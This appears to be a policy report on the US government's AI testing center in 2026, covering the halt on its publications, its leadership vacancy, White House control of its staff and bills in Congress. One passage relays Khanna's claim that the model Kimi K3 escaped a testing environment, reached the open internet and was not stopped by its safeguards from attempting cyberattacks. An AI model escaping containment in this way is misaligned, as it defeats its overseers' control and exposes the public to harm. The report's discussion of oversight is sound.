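The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports. The White House's announcement (2026) describes a system that collects reports of software vulnerabilities, checks them and gets the most urgent ones patched, partly with the help of frontier models. Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with industry. The announcement does not mention NIST or the center.

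Gold Eagle's role as a clearinghouse for software flaws need not affect a unit that tests models, but CNBC reported that it also took over decisions about who could use the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The order does provide for choosing trusted partners, but in the section on model review and only in collaboration with developers.

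If CNBC is right, the government began making the kind of decision the center's findings could best inform, but it did so through a program in which the center has no announced role. The center could still privately give test results to the officials who control access, but it would have no say in their decision. Without a public report, outsiders couldn't compare the center's advice with that decision.

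### What the Journal reported

The Journal's article relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the article, officials told the center to pause its public reports while the administration put the new order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. He did not supervise the center, which is part of the Commerce Department, but he had a larger role in its work by the autumn.

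The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In the week of the Journal's report, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards, and on June 12 Commerce restricted foreign nationals' access to both models. Officials were therefore worried about Anthropic's models, but none of these accounts says the center had a report on Mythos ready to publish.

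The Journal's sources seem to have given two reasons for the halt. One was putting an order into effect, which would justify a short pause, and the other was fear of misuse, which would justify a long one because models will keep getting better at hacking. The administration never said publicly which reason would decide when the center could publish again. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving numerous agencies. She did not dispute the report or explain the halt in that statement.

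Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. The Journal described the executive order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A month earlier, Cairncross had reportedly proposed a separate evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. The instruction to stop publishing could have come from a sincere wish to keep dangerous findings secret or from a wish to make a competitor less visible, and the instruction alone doesn't show which motive was stronger.

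The evidence for the halt is good, even though the first report relied on anonymous sources. The next day, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cited "multiple people familiar with the matter", but was relaying another outlet's reporting, probably the Journal's, so this is not separate confirmation. Transformer later stated as fact that the administration had stopped the center from publishing its assessments. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

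The pause has continued past its most obvious end point, the completion of the new framework. The agencies' deadline passed on August 1, and on August 4 the administration presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). If the center had only been waiting for the new system to be designed, it could have resumed publishing that month. Officials could reply that they are still carrying out the order, because it tells agencies to "maintain" the testing process as well as develop it, but on that reading the pause could continue indefinitely.

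The administration also kept the framework secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only the companies that might take part would see the details. Fortune found that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. The NSA's deputy director then confirmed the agency's interest in testing but did not say which companies had joined, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

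In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents. This makes it less likely that the halt in publishing depends on who leads the center. The halt began under one director and continued under another, and Cairncross's office, which helped impose it, also withheld documents about a framework led by other agencies.

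### What the halt covered

The administration has not published the instruction, so its exact limits are unknown. Gizmodo describes it as covering public reports on the center's reviews of AI models, and Hsiao describes it as covering reports on the capabilities of leading models. The Associated Press's wording, that the center had stopped publishing "its research", is broader. The narrower descriptions are probably more accurate, because they come from reporting on the instruction itself and because NIST has since posted items on two Chinese models, which a ban on all publishing would have prevented unless officials made exceptions.

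It is less clear whether the halt was supposed to cover Chinese models. The stated worry was about Mythos, an American model, but the center's best-known public assessments were of Chinese ones, including an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro posted on May 1, less than six weeks before the Journal's report. As Khanna pointed out in August, the White House's AI Action Plan told the center to "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. A halt on such evaluations would go against the plan, although the words "as appropriate" leave room for one.

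The center continued to test models. The Journal's sources expected it to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Two sources familiar with the center later told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as before. The center also seems to have tested the Anthropic model that the June dispute was about a few days before Commerce's order took the model offline, which would put the test very close to the date of the Journal's report.

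Developers often publish a document on a new model's abilities and risks, known as a model card or system card, but the cards Transformer looked at did not make up for the center's missing reports. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute but none found by the American center. The center may have found fewer problems, or it may have reported them on condition that the companies kept them private.

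### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

An assessment that helps defenders can also help attackers. If the center reports that a model can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, criminals learn which model to try. If the report also describes how testers got past the model's safeguards, criminals learn how to do the same. The danger is greatest when the developer has not yet fixed the problem. It is also serious for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

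Secrecy may also help the center get access to unreleased models, since a company that expects an embarrassing public report may lend fewer of them. The executive order promises participants confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. A public report could also undermine the classified tests. If the center published a model's results on hacking tasks and the government then treated that model as covered, outsiders could start to work out the secret threshold. That risk would justify withholding some cyber results while the NSA sets up its process.

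Secrecy also creates security risks, however. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to notice if the tests are wrong.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published in October by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, takes up this last problem. It argues that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order clearly lets the director set the threshold, but it is vaguer about who decides on individual models and provides only that developers can consult "the Federal Government" about them. Still, if the NSA runs the tests and controls the threshold, Liu's description is probably accurate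 in practice.

Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Her plan would allow outside scrutiny without revealing the test results, though it would take some time and money. However, it would not help a hospital or small business decide whether a model is safe to use.

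Senator Ted Budd argued on behalf of those users in his letter of June 26. He wrote that the center had exposed serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, so that developers and businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products, and had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones. He argued that published findings also help other researchers, including the independent groups that leading companies use to test their models for vulnerabilities.

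Budd wanted the NSA and the center to work together, and was not trying to take work away from the intelligence agencies. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure. He asked only that the administration let the center continue its mission and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. Four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented the letter more forcefully, as a call to start publishing again, although the letter would allow officials to withhold a good deal.

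Budd also thought the order let the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. That reading is possible but not the most natural. The order calls for sharing "as appropriate" without specifying who decides, and the decision it then assigns to the NSA director seems to be the one about the threshold. In any case, that part of the order concerns the new classified assessments and gives the NSA no explicit power over unclassified reports by a unit of Commerce, so the halt must rest on the administration's general control of its own agencies.

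The case for secrecy is strong for working exploits, methods of defeating safeguards, and cyber results that might reveal the threshold, but much weaker for a summary of a model's abilities or a warning that a widely used product follows malicious instructions. The center could delay a report until the developer had fixed the problem, or leave out the technical details, as security researchers routinely do when they disclose software flaws. A blanket halt also prevents the center from publishing on subjects the classified tests don't cover, such as political censorship in Chinese models. The administration has not publicly explained why delays and redactions would not be enough.

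Publication also matters more to the center than it would to a regulator, because a public finding is one of the center's few ways to pressure a developer or official who would rather ignore it.

### The questions from Congress in August

Budd had asked the administration to allow publication but had not asked why it had stopped. In August, Democrats sent two letters, ten days apart, demanding an explanation.

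Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote first, in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3. They addressed six officials, including Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and Kratsios, and asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary. They complained mainly about the June restrictions. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut off both models for everyone within hours. Getting the restrictions fully lifted took eighteen days of private negotiation. The senators argued that customers who can't predict such decisions may switch to Chinese models.

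The senators listed nine points for the administration to address, including its legal authority, its standards for restricting a model and a company's right to challenge a decision. Two of the points directly concern the center. The senators asked which agencies and officials evaluate risks and make decisions, and they named the center among the bodies whose role needed explaining. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, but they did not ask about the publication halt.

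In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna asked for the "specific justifications" for blocking the center's assessment reports, for the directors' exits, and for the removal of the May web page. His three other questions were about Chinese models. He asked how Commerce would respond to security problems with Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, how it would manage the risks of Chinese open-weight models while the center had no permanent director, and whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He set a deadline of September 1.

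Khanna treated the vacancy and the lack of published findings as parts of the same instability. The committee Democrats' press release, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026), linked them more closely, saying that the center had stopped publishing on content manipulation "in the absence of permanent leadership". But the general halt came before the vacancy. Khanna was describing the lack of propaganda results in the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models, and the timing alone doesn't rule out that the vacancy had some effect on those. However, officials had already restricted what the center could publish while it had a director, so the vacancy isn't needed to explain the omission.

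The Associated Press wrote in November that Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped, but its story includes no answer from the administration. The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the center.

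## Arvind Raman: acting director since July 2026

Arvind Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University until June 30, 2026, when Howard Lutnick swore him in as director of NIST. Three weeks later Fall resigned, and Raman also became acting director of the center. The NIST job was his first in the federal government, according to *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026) by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.

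Raman is a mechanical engineer with degrees from Delhi, Purdue and Berkeley. He joined Purdue as an assistant professor in 2000 and became dean in February 2023. NIST lists his research fields as human biomechanics, electronics manufacturing and atomic force microscopy, which maps a surface in fine detail by running a sharp tip across it. He had often worked with NIST scientists on nanotechnology, so he knew the agency and its main work, measurement. This experience is some preparation for running a center that must determine whether its tests measure what they are supposed to. But his listed fields do not include AI, and he had not worked at an AI company, as Burns had, or in national security, as Fall had.

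*Trump Nominates Engineer Arvind Raman as Next NIST Director* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that Congress received Raman's nomination on October 2, 2025, before the White House announced it. The Senate confirmed him on May 18, 2026. When NIST described his new duties in early July, it said he would encourage research that applies AI to semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology and manufacturing. It did not mention the center or the testing of frontier models, which became his direct responsibility two weeks later.

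### What he said about AI at his hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee questioned Raman on March 5, 2026. He promised to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan and praised NIST's work on AI measurement and cybersecurity standards (Zhang, 2026, *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*).

The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted NIST to return to its "intended, non-regulatory function". He complained that under Biden it had strayed from its scientific mission by publishing the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks. Cruz asked Raman to commit to keeping "divisive left-wing ideology" out of NIST, even when it came "under the guise of 'safety'", and Raman said he would.

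That promise commits him to little at the center, which had dropped "safety" from its name nine months earlier and whose tests the administration describes as national-security work. The promise matters more for the framework. Under the AI Action Plan, NIST was already supposed to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Three weeks after the hearing, NIST listed a revised framework among its coming publications.

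The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, asked whether setting standards was the most important thing NIST does. Raman said it was "extremely important" for America to lead in setting them, because this opened markets for American technology and put American values behind international commerce. Cantwell said some people in the administration heard "standards" and thought of regulation, and she asked him to be "a loud voice" for voluntary standards.

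At the hearing, senators questioned the man who would supervise the center, which had by then been without a permanent director for more than a year. They spent much of their time on semiconductors and manufacturing, and Zhang's account includes no question about the center or about testing models before release.

### Two jobs

Raman was already responsible for the center as head of NIST. When Fall left, a Commerce spokesperson told Johnson that Raman would "continue to oversee" it and also serve as its acting director.

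Holding both jobs has some advantages. Raman can settle questions between the center and the rest of NIST himself, for instance by telling a laboratory to lend the center staff. As a Senate-confirmed under secretary of commerce, he also has a higher rank than Fall had.

But a separate director could ask the head of NIST for more money or staff, or object to a decision, and the head of NIST would have to answer. Raman now has to weigh the center's needs against those of his other programs, and nobody at the center has a director's standing to argue with him. If he gets the balance wrong, Lutnick is the next person who could correct him.

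The other programs are much larger. NIST's website lists five research laboratories, a neutron research center, the government's time services and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of known software flaws. NIST also houses CHIPS for America, which uses money from a 2022 law to fund semiconductor manufacturing and research. NIST's organization chart of September 2025 shows four branches under the director, covering CHIPS, the laboratories, services to industry, and management. It does not show the center, but it may leave out small units.

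Raman had to deal with disputes over several of these programs. According to Zhang, Cruz objected to the government taking shares in semiconductor companies, including an $8.9 billion stake in Intel. Cantwell wanted a full account of how NIST would meet the goals of the 2022 law after the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion from the nonprofit that ran a national semiconductor research center. Senators from both parties also asked why NIST had withheld money from a program that helps small manufacturers. Raman promised to restore the money once an inspector general's investigation was resolved. That program received $175 million for fiscal year 2026, more than seventeen times what CAISSI gets in a year.

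Raman has help running NIST. In February 2026, NIST's *Our Leadership Team* listed a deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, and associate directors for the laboratories, industry services and management. Burkhardt had been running NIST as acting director since January 2025. If Burkhardt is still there, Raman could leave much of the agency to him and concentrate on the center. How Raman divides his time is not public.

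### Who runs the center day to day

Raman is unlikely to manage the center's tests himself. The chief of staff, who in March 2026 was Andrew Kane, would be the natural person to keep the office running, but it is not publicly clear whether Kane still has the job. The Associated Press reported in November that the center had "experienced departures", but did not say who had left. In October, news came out that three senior officials were to move to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) noted that their names had not been disclosed, so it is unknown whether the chief of staff was one of them.

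The center's six teams probably make most technical decisions, such as which tests to run on a new model and how to interpret the results. But a team leader can't easily settle a dispute with another agency over who tests a model, or decide what to tell a developer who objects to a finding. Those decisions need someone senior, and because the acting director is part-time, they either wait for Raman or go to someone the public can't identify.

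### What an acting director can do

The 210-day limit on acting officials in the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 almost certainly does not apply to the center's director, because the act covers only posts that need the Senate's consent. Lutnick set up the center in its present form by announcement, and Burns and Fall both took the job without a Senate vote. In the spring of 2026, MeriTalk reported, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, was calling for a law to make the center a permanent part of NIST. This suggests that no law then required the center to exist or to have a director. When Khanna wrote in August about waiting for a new director to be "nominated", he was probably using the word loosely.

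Even if the act applied, Raman would be within its 210-day limit, which would run from Fall's resignation to mid-February 2027. Acting officials can also serve longer than that, because the act allows extra time at the start of a presidency and while a nomination is before the Senate. Burkhardt, for example, was acting director of NIST, a post the act does cover, for about seventeen months.

Commerce's statement about Raman's appointment does not specify his powers as acting director. This probably matters less than it would for most acting officials, because he also runs NIST, which the center is part of. As head of NIST, he should be able to hire people or sign an agreement with a developer, within his budget and subject to the department's approval. It would be hard to challenge one of his decisions legally on the ground that he was only acting director.

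The limits on publication, however, come from above NIST. Raman could ask National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the other officials behind the halt to lift it, but he could not safely ignore them. Fall was in the same position in June, and a permanent director would be too.

The White House may also have a say in much more than publication. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, to co-manage the center, according to Reuters. The invitation was six months old when it became public in October, which would date it to about April. If the official was right, Lutnick offered to share control of the center before Raman arrived, around the time Burns and Fall were starting, so Raman's acting status can't explain why he has to share control.

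### The search for a permanent director

In July, Commerce told Axios that it expected to fill the post within weeks. By December 5, 2026, the post had been vacant for 138 days.

There has been little public news of the search since. Khanna wrote in mid-August that a choice was still several weeks away, but his only source was the July Axios report. Lutnick does not appear to have answered Khanna's letter publicly. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader. Commerce does not seem to have appointed anyone since, and no candidate's name seems to have become public at any point.

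The Senate took more than seven months to confirm Raman's own nomination, but it has no vote on the center's director, so it can't be the reason for the delay. Commerce replaced Burns within days in April, and it could have done the same in July by moving another senior adviser into the job.

The department may have taken longer because, after two directors in three months, it wanted to check candidates more thoroughly with the White House. Good candidates may also have hesitated without knowing whether they could publish the center's findings, or whether they would answer to Raman, Lutnick or the White House. Those questions were harder to answer by October than in July. The administration may also have stopped looking while it decided what the center was for. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations, and the department has not given its own.

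The vacancy after Elizabeth Kelly left lasted about fourteen months, so the current one is not especially long for the center. But the department does not seem to have promised a quick replacement for Kelly.

### A stopgap, or a center without an advocate?

The arrangement is arguably ordinary. When a unit loses its head, the official one level up often takes over, and Raman already supervised the center. Acting officials are also common at NIST. Three of the five leaders on its leadership page in February 2026 were acting, including the head of the agency. The center also published research and signed agreements during its first vacancy.

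The other view is that a center with no power to compel anyone needs a full-time advocate. The day after Fall resigned, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that federal AI oversight had been left without a permanent head. That is a little overstated, because the June executive order had already given the NSA and other agencies the lead on testing models for cyber risks. But competition with those agencies is also a reason to want a full-time director, because the NSA's director can argue for its role in testing, while Raman can give the center only part of his attention.

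Khanna made the argument more strongly, writing that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind American ones and that the lack of a permanent director made the situation "far riskier". His example was Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model, which he said had escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. The example shows why the center's work is urgent, but it is weaker evidence that the vacancy increased the risk. The center had already assessed Kimi K3 with its British counterpart in July and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna did not cite any test or warning that the vacancy had prevented.

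An official with two jobs is not necessarily a weak advocate, as Britain's AI Security Institute shows. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which Transformer cited as one of the institute's close links to government. Like the American center, the institute has no regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence. Leung's second job is about AI and gives her direct access to the prime minister, while Raman's is running NIST, a large science agency in which testing AI models is a small part of the work. He has access to the commerce secretary, but he must also use it for semiconductors, manufacturing and everything else NIST does.

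The stopgap view was convincing in July, when the department expected to fill the post within weeks and Raman had just started. It has weakened every month since. Even so, a full-time advocate might not have achieved much. Fall was one, at least formally, and he could not keep the May agreements on the center's website or prevent the publication halt. A permanent director would probably have been most useful in the autumn, when the White House was deciding where the center's senior staff should work and whom they should answer to. Raman may have argued the center's side in private, but there is no public record of it.

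## Senior staff reporting to the White House, autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, news reports described the White House drawing the center's senior staff away from the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Howard Lutnick had already invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the center. Reuters, which relayed the story on October 12, dated the invitation to six months earlier, about a week before Collin Burns seems to have started as director.

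"Six months" is probably a round figure, and Lutnick may have made the offer after the White House forced Burns out, hoping to avoid another clash. No one has confirmed that sequence, but it makes more sense than the one an exact date would imply. If the date is exact, Commerce was offering the White House a share in running the center while hiring a director it had apparently not cleared with the White House.

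It is not clear whether Kratsios and Cairncross accepted. In May Cairncross was reportedly proposing a rival evaluation center, which would be odd for a co-manager of this one. Either way, the White House was already giving the center orders. Gold reported for CNN at the end of August, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, that the White House had told the center to delete its May 5 announcement because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. This is a more specific reason than the "sensitivity" the Washington Post had reported. Gold's sources said the center was also told to step back, stop communicating with the public, and not meet with other agencies.

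### The October and November reports

A White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The article did not name the three. The official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

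The two anonymous officials were probably defending their own sides. The Commerce official's account makes the department look cooperative, while the White House official's makes Commerce look like the obstacle. If Gold's sources are right, the White House caused some of the trouble, since a center that can't attend interagency meetings will coordinate badly. The White House official may have had other problems in mind, such as disagreements with Lutnick or slow answers from an acting director who also runs NIST, but Reuters gives no examples.

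The White House may also have wanted the expertise. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that Sriram Krishnan, one of the main architects of Trump's AI policy, was about to leave, and that Cairncross's head of policy, Thomas Lind, also planned to go. Gold puts the center's staff at roughly 30, so three senior people would be about a tenth of it. They may also have been hard to spare. Paul Christiano was still the center's head of AI safety in mid-July, according to Transformer, but by late August Gold described him as its former senior technical adviser.

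On November 8 the Associated Press published a second account, carried by ABC News. Two former government officials said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials knew about the conversations, which were still going on, and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The story does not identify the office or give the number of staff involved. Its headline, that staff "are reporting" to the White House, goes further than its text.

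Both reports describe senior people at a Commerce unit answering to the White House. The October report relies on serving officials and the November report on former ones, so the second is probably independent confirmation of the first. The former officials could have been influenced by the October story, but they claimed to have their own knowledge of the talks. The reports differ mainly in how far the change went, since the October report describes a planned move of three people to two named bosses and the November report describes only an informal request.

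The simplest way to reconcile them is that the administration started with the informal part. Federal agencies often lend employees to the White House for months at a time while keeping them on the agency's payroll, an arrangement called a detail. Informal reporting doesn't even require a detail, since staff can brief a White House official every morning from their usual offices.

There is no public evidence that a formal transfer had taken place by early December. Moving the whole center out of NIST would affect its budget, its agreements with developers and its acting director, and would be hard to hide, so the lack of evidence is good reason to think the center had not moved. It is much weaker evidence about three employees, whom Commerce could lend without telling anyone. Most likely, some senior staff were taking direction from the White House in November while they and the center still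 formally belonged to Commerce.

### Who had authority over the center

The plan ran into a problem within six weeks, when Cairncross lost his job. On November 19, Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead the Office of the National Cyber Director (The White House, *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director*, 2026). The next day, *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a source who said Trump had "fully supported" firing Cairncross.

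Davies had been in the job in an acting capacity for only a few days when Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent post. Starks (2026) explained in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* that a nominee cannot also be the acting holder. The acting job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) first reported this in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, along with the news that Davies would work under Clayton as a senior adviser until the Senate confirms her.

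Neither account links Cairncross's exit to the center. He had been in a dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent since at least June. According to Axios, Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Congress created Cairncross's office in 2021 to oversee the government's response to new cyber issues, but Lawfare found it unclear whether the office was driving the response to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models.

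Clayton became director of national intelligence in August, and in early October Trump made him AI czar, the official who coordinates the government's approach to AI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

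By the end of November, authority over the center looked roughly like this:

| Official | Posts | Formal authority over the center | Reported or likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvind Raman | NIST director and the center's acting director | Supervises its staff and work | May now share senior staff with the White House |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Supervises Raman and picks the center's director | Reportedly offered the White House a share in managing it |
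| Michael Kratsios | Head of OSTP | None known | Was to receive reports from three senior officials |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence, AI czar, chair of the Super Intelligence Force, acting National Cyber Director | None known | Coordinates AI policy and has taken over Cairncross's office |
| Kirsten Davies | Senior adviser and nominee for National Cyber Director | None | Would take over that office from Clayton if confirmed |

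The White House officials are outside the formal chain of command, but they work closer to the president than Raman does, and Lutnick reportedly invited two of their offices to get involved. Without Lutnick's backing, Raman would find it hard to refuse an instruction from Clayton or Kratsios.

If the three officials were supposed to report to whoever is National Cyber Director, Cairncross's departure means that one of their bosses is now the director of national intelligence. The same official would reportedly have overseen the rival evaluation center that Cairncross proposed. CAISSI remains at Commerce, but the director of national intelligence may have gained some control over its senior staff. It is also possible that Kratsios now handles CAISSI alone, or that the reporting plan lapsed when Cairncross left.

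Clayton may keep the acting job for some time. Starks reports that senators have placed holds on Trump's nominee to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to try to delay his confirmation until 2027, and Davies could face similar holds. Clayton also heads the office that helped impose the publication halt, so he is probably as well placed as anyone below the president to lift it.

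### The Accord and its auditors

On September 29, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with Trump. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

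It is unclear whether the center has any part in this. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, so the center had no announced monitoring role then. The center does have a role in the administration's separate framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters, but that role is hard to assess from outside because the administration has kept the framework secret.

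The audits check whether a company has sound internal controls and follows them, whereas the center's evaluators usually try to find out what a model can do. But NIST has long experience writing voluntary standards, and writing them for internal controls would suit it well. Someone also needs to decide who is qualified to audit an AI company, because a company that hires its own auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

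When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House replied with a statement about the Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. David Sacks, the former AI czar, joined that council earlier in the year. The center would be a natural contributor to the report, since it tests models for many of the risks the report would presumably cover. The statement, as quoted by the Associated Press, does not mention the center.

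### The dispute over independence

Critics of the new arrangement worry that the administration could politicize technical decisions on issues from cybersecurity to biological weapons. The Associated Press reports a fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" could make policy in this area.

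The center has never had much legal independence. Lutnick works for the president, and the White House was able to remove Burns, take down a web page and help stop the center's reports while everyone involved was still at Commerce. But the center did have some distance from the White House. Its evaluators worked inside a measurement agency with a reputation for technical neutrality, and their results normally passed through managers who were not negotiating with the companies. A White House official who wants a model released, or wants to punish its developer, has a stronger interest in the test result than those managers.

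That interest would matter less if the center still published its assessments of American models, because outside researchers could repeat the tests and notice if an official had softened a finding. Now only the developer and a few officials see the results, and either may prefer mild ones. There could also be pressure to make findings harsher. The administration spent much of 2026 in a fight with Anthropic, and a harsh assessment of its models could have been useful to the company's opponents. There is no public example of anyone altering the center's findings in either direction, so this remains a concern about incentives.

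Supporters of the move reply that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The case for prominence is fairly good. Transformer described the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models as the result of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The center's own tests apparently had little effect on the decision. An evaluator who worked closely with the decision-makers might have had more influence.

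Britain offers some support for this view. Transformer notes that the interim director appointed to Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute still appears to have more influence than the American center, so a connection to the intelligence services need not ruin an evaluator's reputation. But the British institute has a far larger staff and remains a distinct organization, whereas the American plan would take senior people away from a small center.

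The argument about money is weaker because Congress provides most of the center's budget. The White House can ask for more but cannot provide it by moving a few officials. Members of Congress who distrust the administration might hesitate to fund a testing center that seems to work for the president's staff.

The White House could probably get most of the benefit without the transfer by letting the center attend interagency meetings again and inviting its evaluators to brief decision-makers, while leaving them reporting to NIST. The case for moving them would be stronger if officials explained what the coordination problems were and why ordinary briefings had not solved those problems.

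### Proposed remedies

OpenAI was among those asking for a stronger center before most of this became public. Gizmodo dates OpenAI's call to the week before the June 9 report of the publication halt, so the company was not reacting to the halt. As a developer, OpenAI would be better served by a well-funded center with no power to block a release than by a licensing agency, but it could also want competent testing for its own sake. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that some risks are hard for anyone but the government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

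The center had about $15 million in 2026, according to Transformer. That includes the $10 million appropriation usually quoted and part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. On that basis, its British counterpart has almost six times as much money. The Associated Press gives a higher ratio because it counts only the appropriation.

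By the summer, the AI Security and Innovation Act had gone further in Congress than any other proposal. The House Science Committee considered it in the last week of June. The bill would write the center and its responsibilities into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted considerably more, but a procedural rule kept them from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought the bill would let the center do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

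Transformer argues that a statute would help to insulate the center from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. A statute would protect the center's existence, but it would protect its independence only through specific provisions. If Congress required only that the center exist and test models, the White House could still borrow its staff and hold back its reports. To settle the present dispute, a bill would need to specify whom the director reports to, when the center may publish, and perhaps how long staff may work elsewhere. The AI Security and Innovation Act does call for a study of whether the center should leave NIST, either for another Commerce office or to become a separate agency within the department, and whether it needs more powers and money.

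A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million for the center. One section would move the center out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license and oversee independent organizations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. This would settle who checks the auditors, which the Accord leaves open. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Most Democrats objected to that, and by July their objections had nearly ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Obernolte and Trahan were trying to pass parts of it separately.

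Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to another department because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a company its product is dangerous. The Energy Department has national-security expertise and powerful computers, the Pentagon knows about military uses, and the State Department knows about diplomacy. Some administration officials have favored routing tests through the National Security Agency (NSA), which already works with the center. Opponents told Gold that only the center has the right staff and that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. A move into the White House was also under discussion by late August, six weeks before The Information reported the plan for the three officials.

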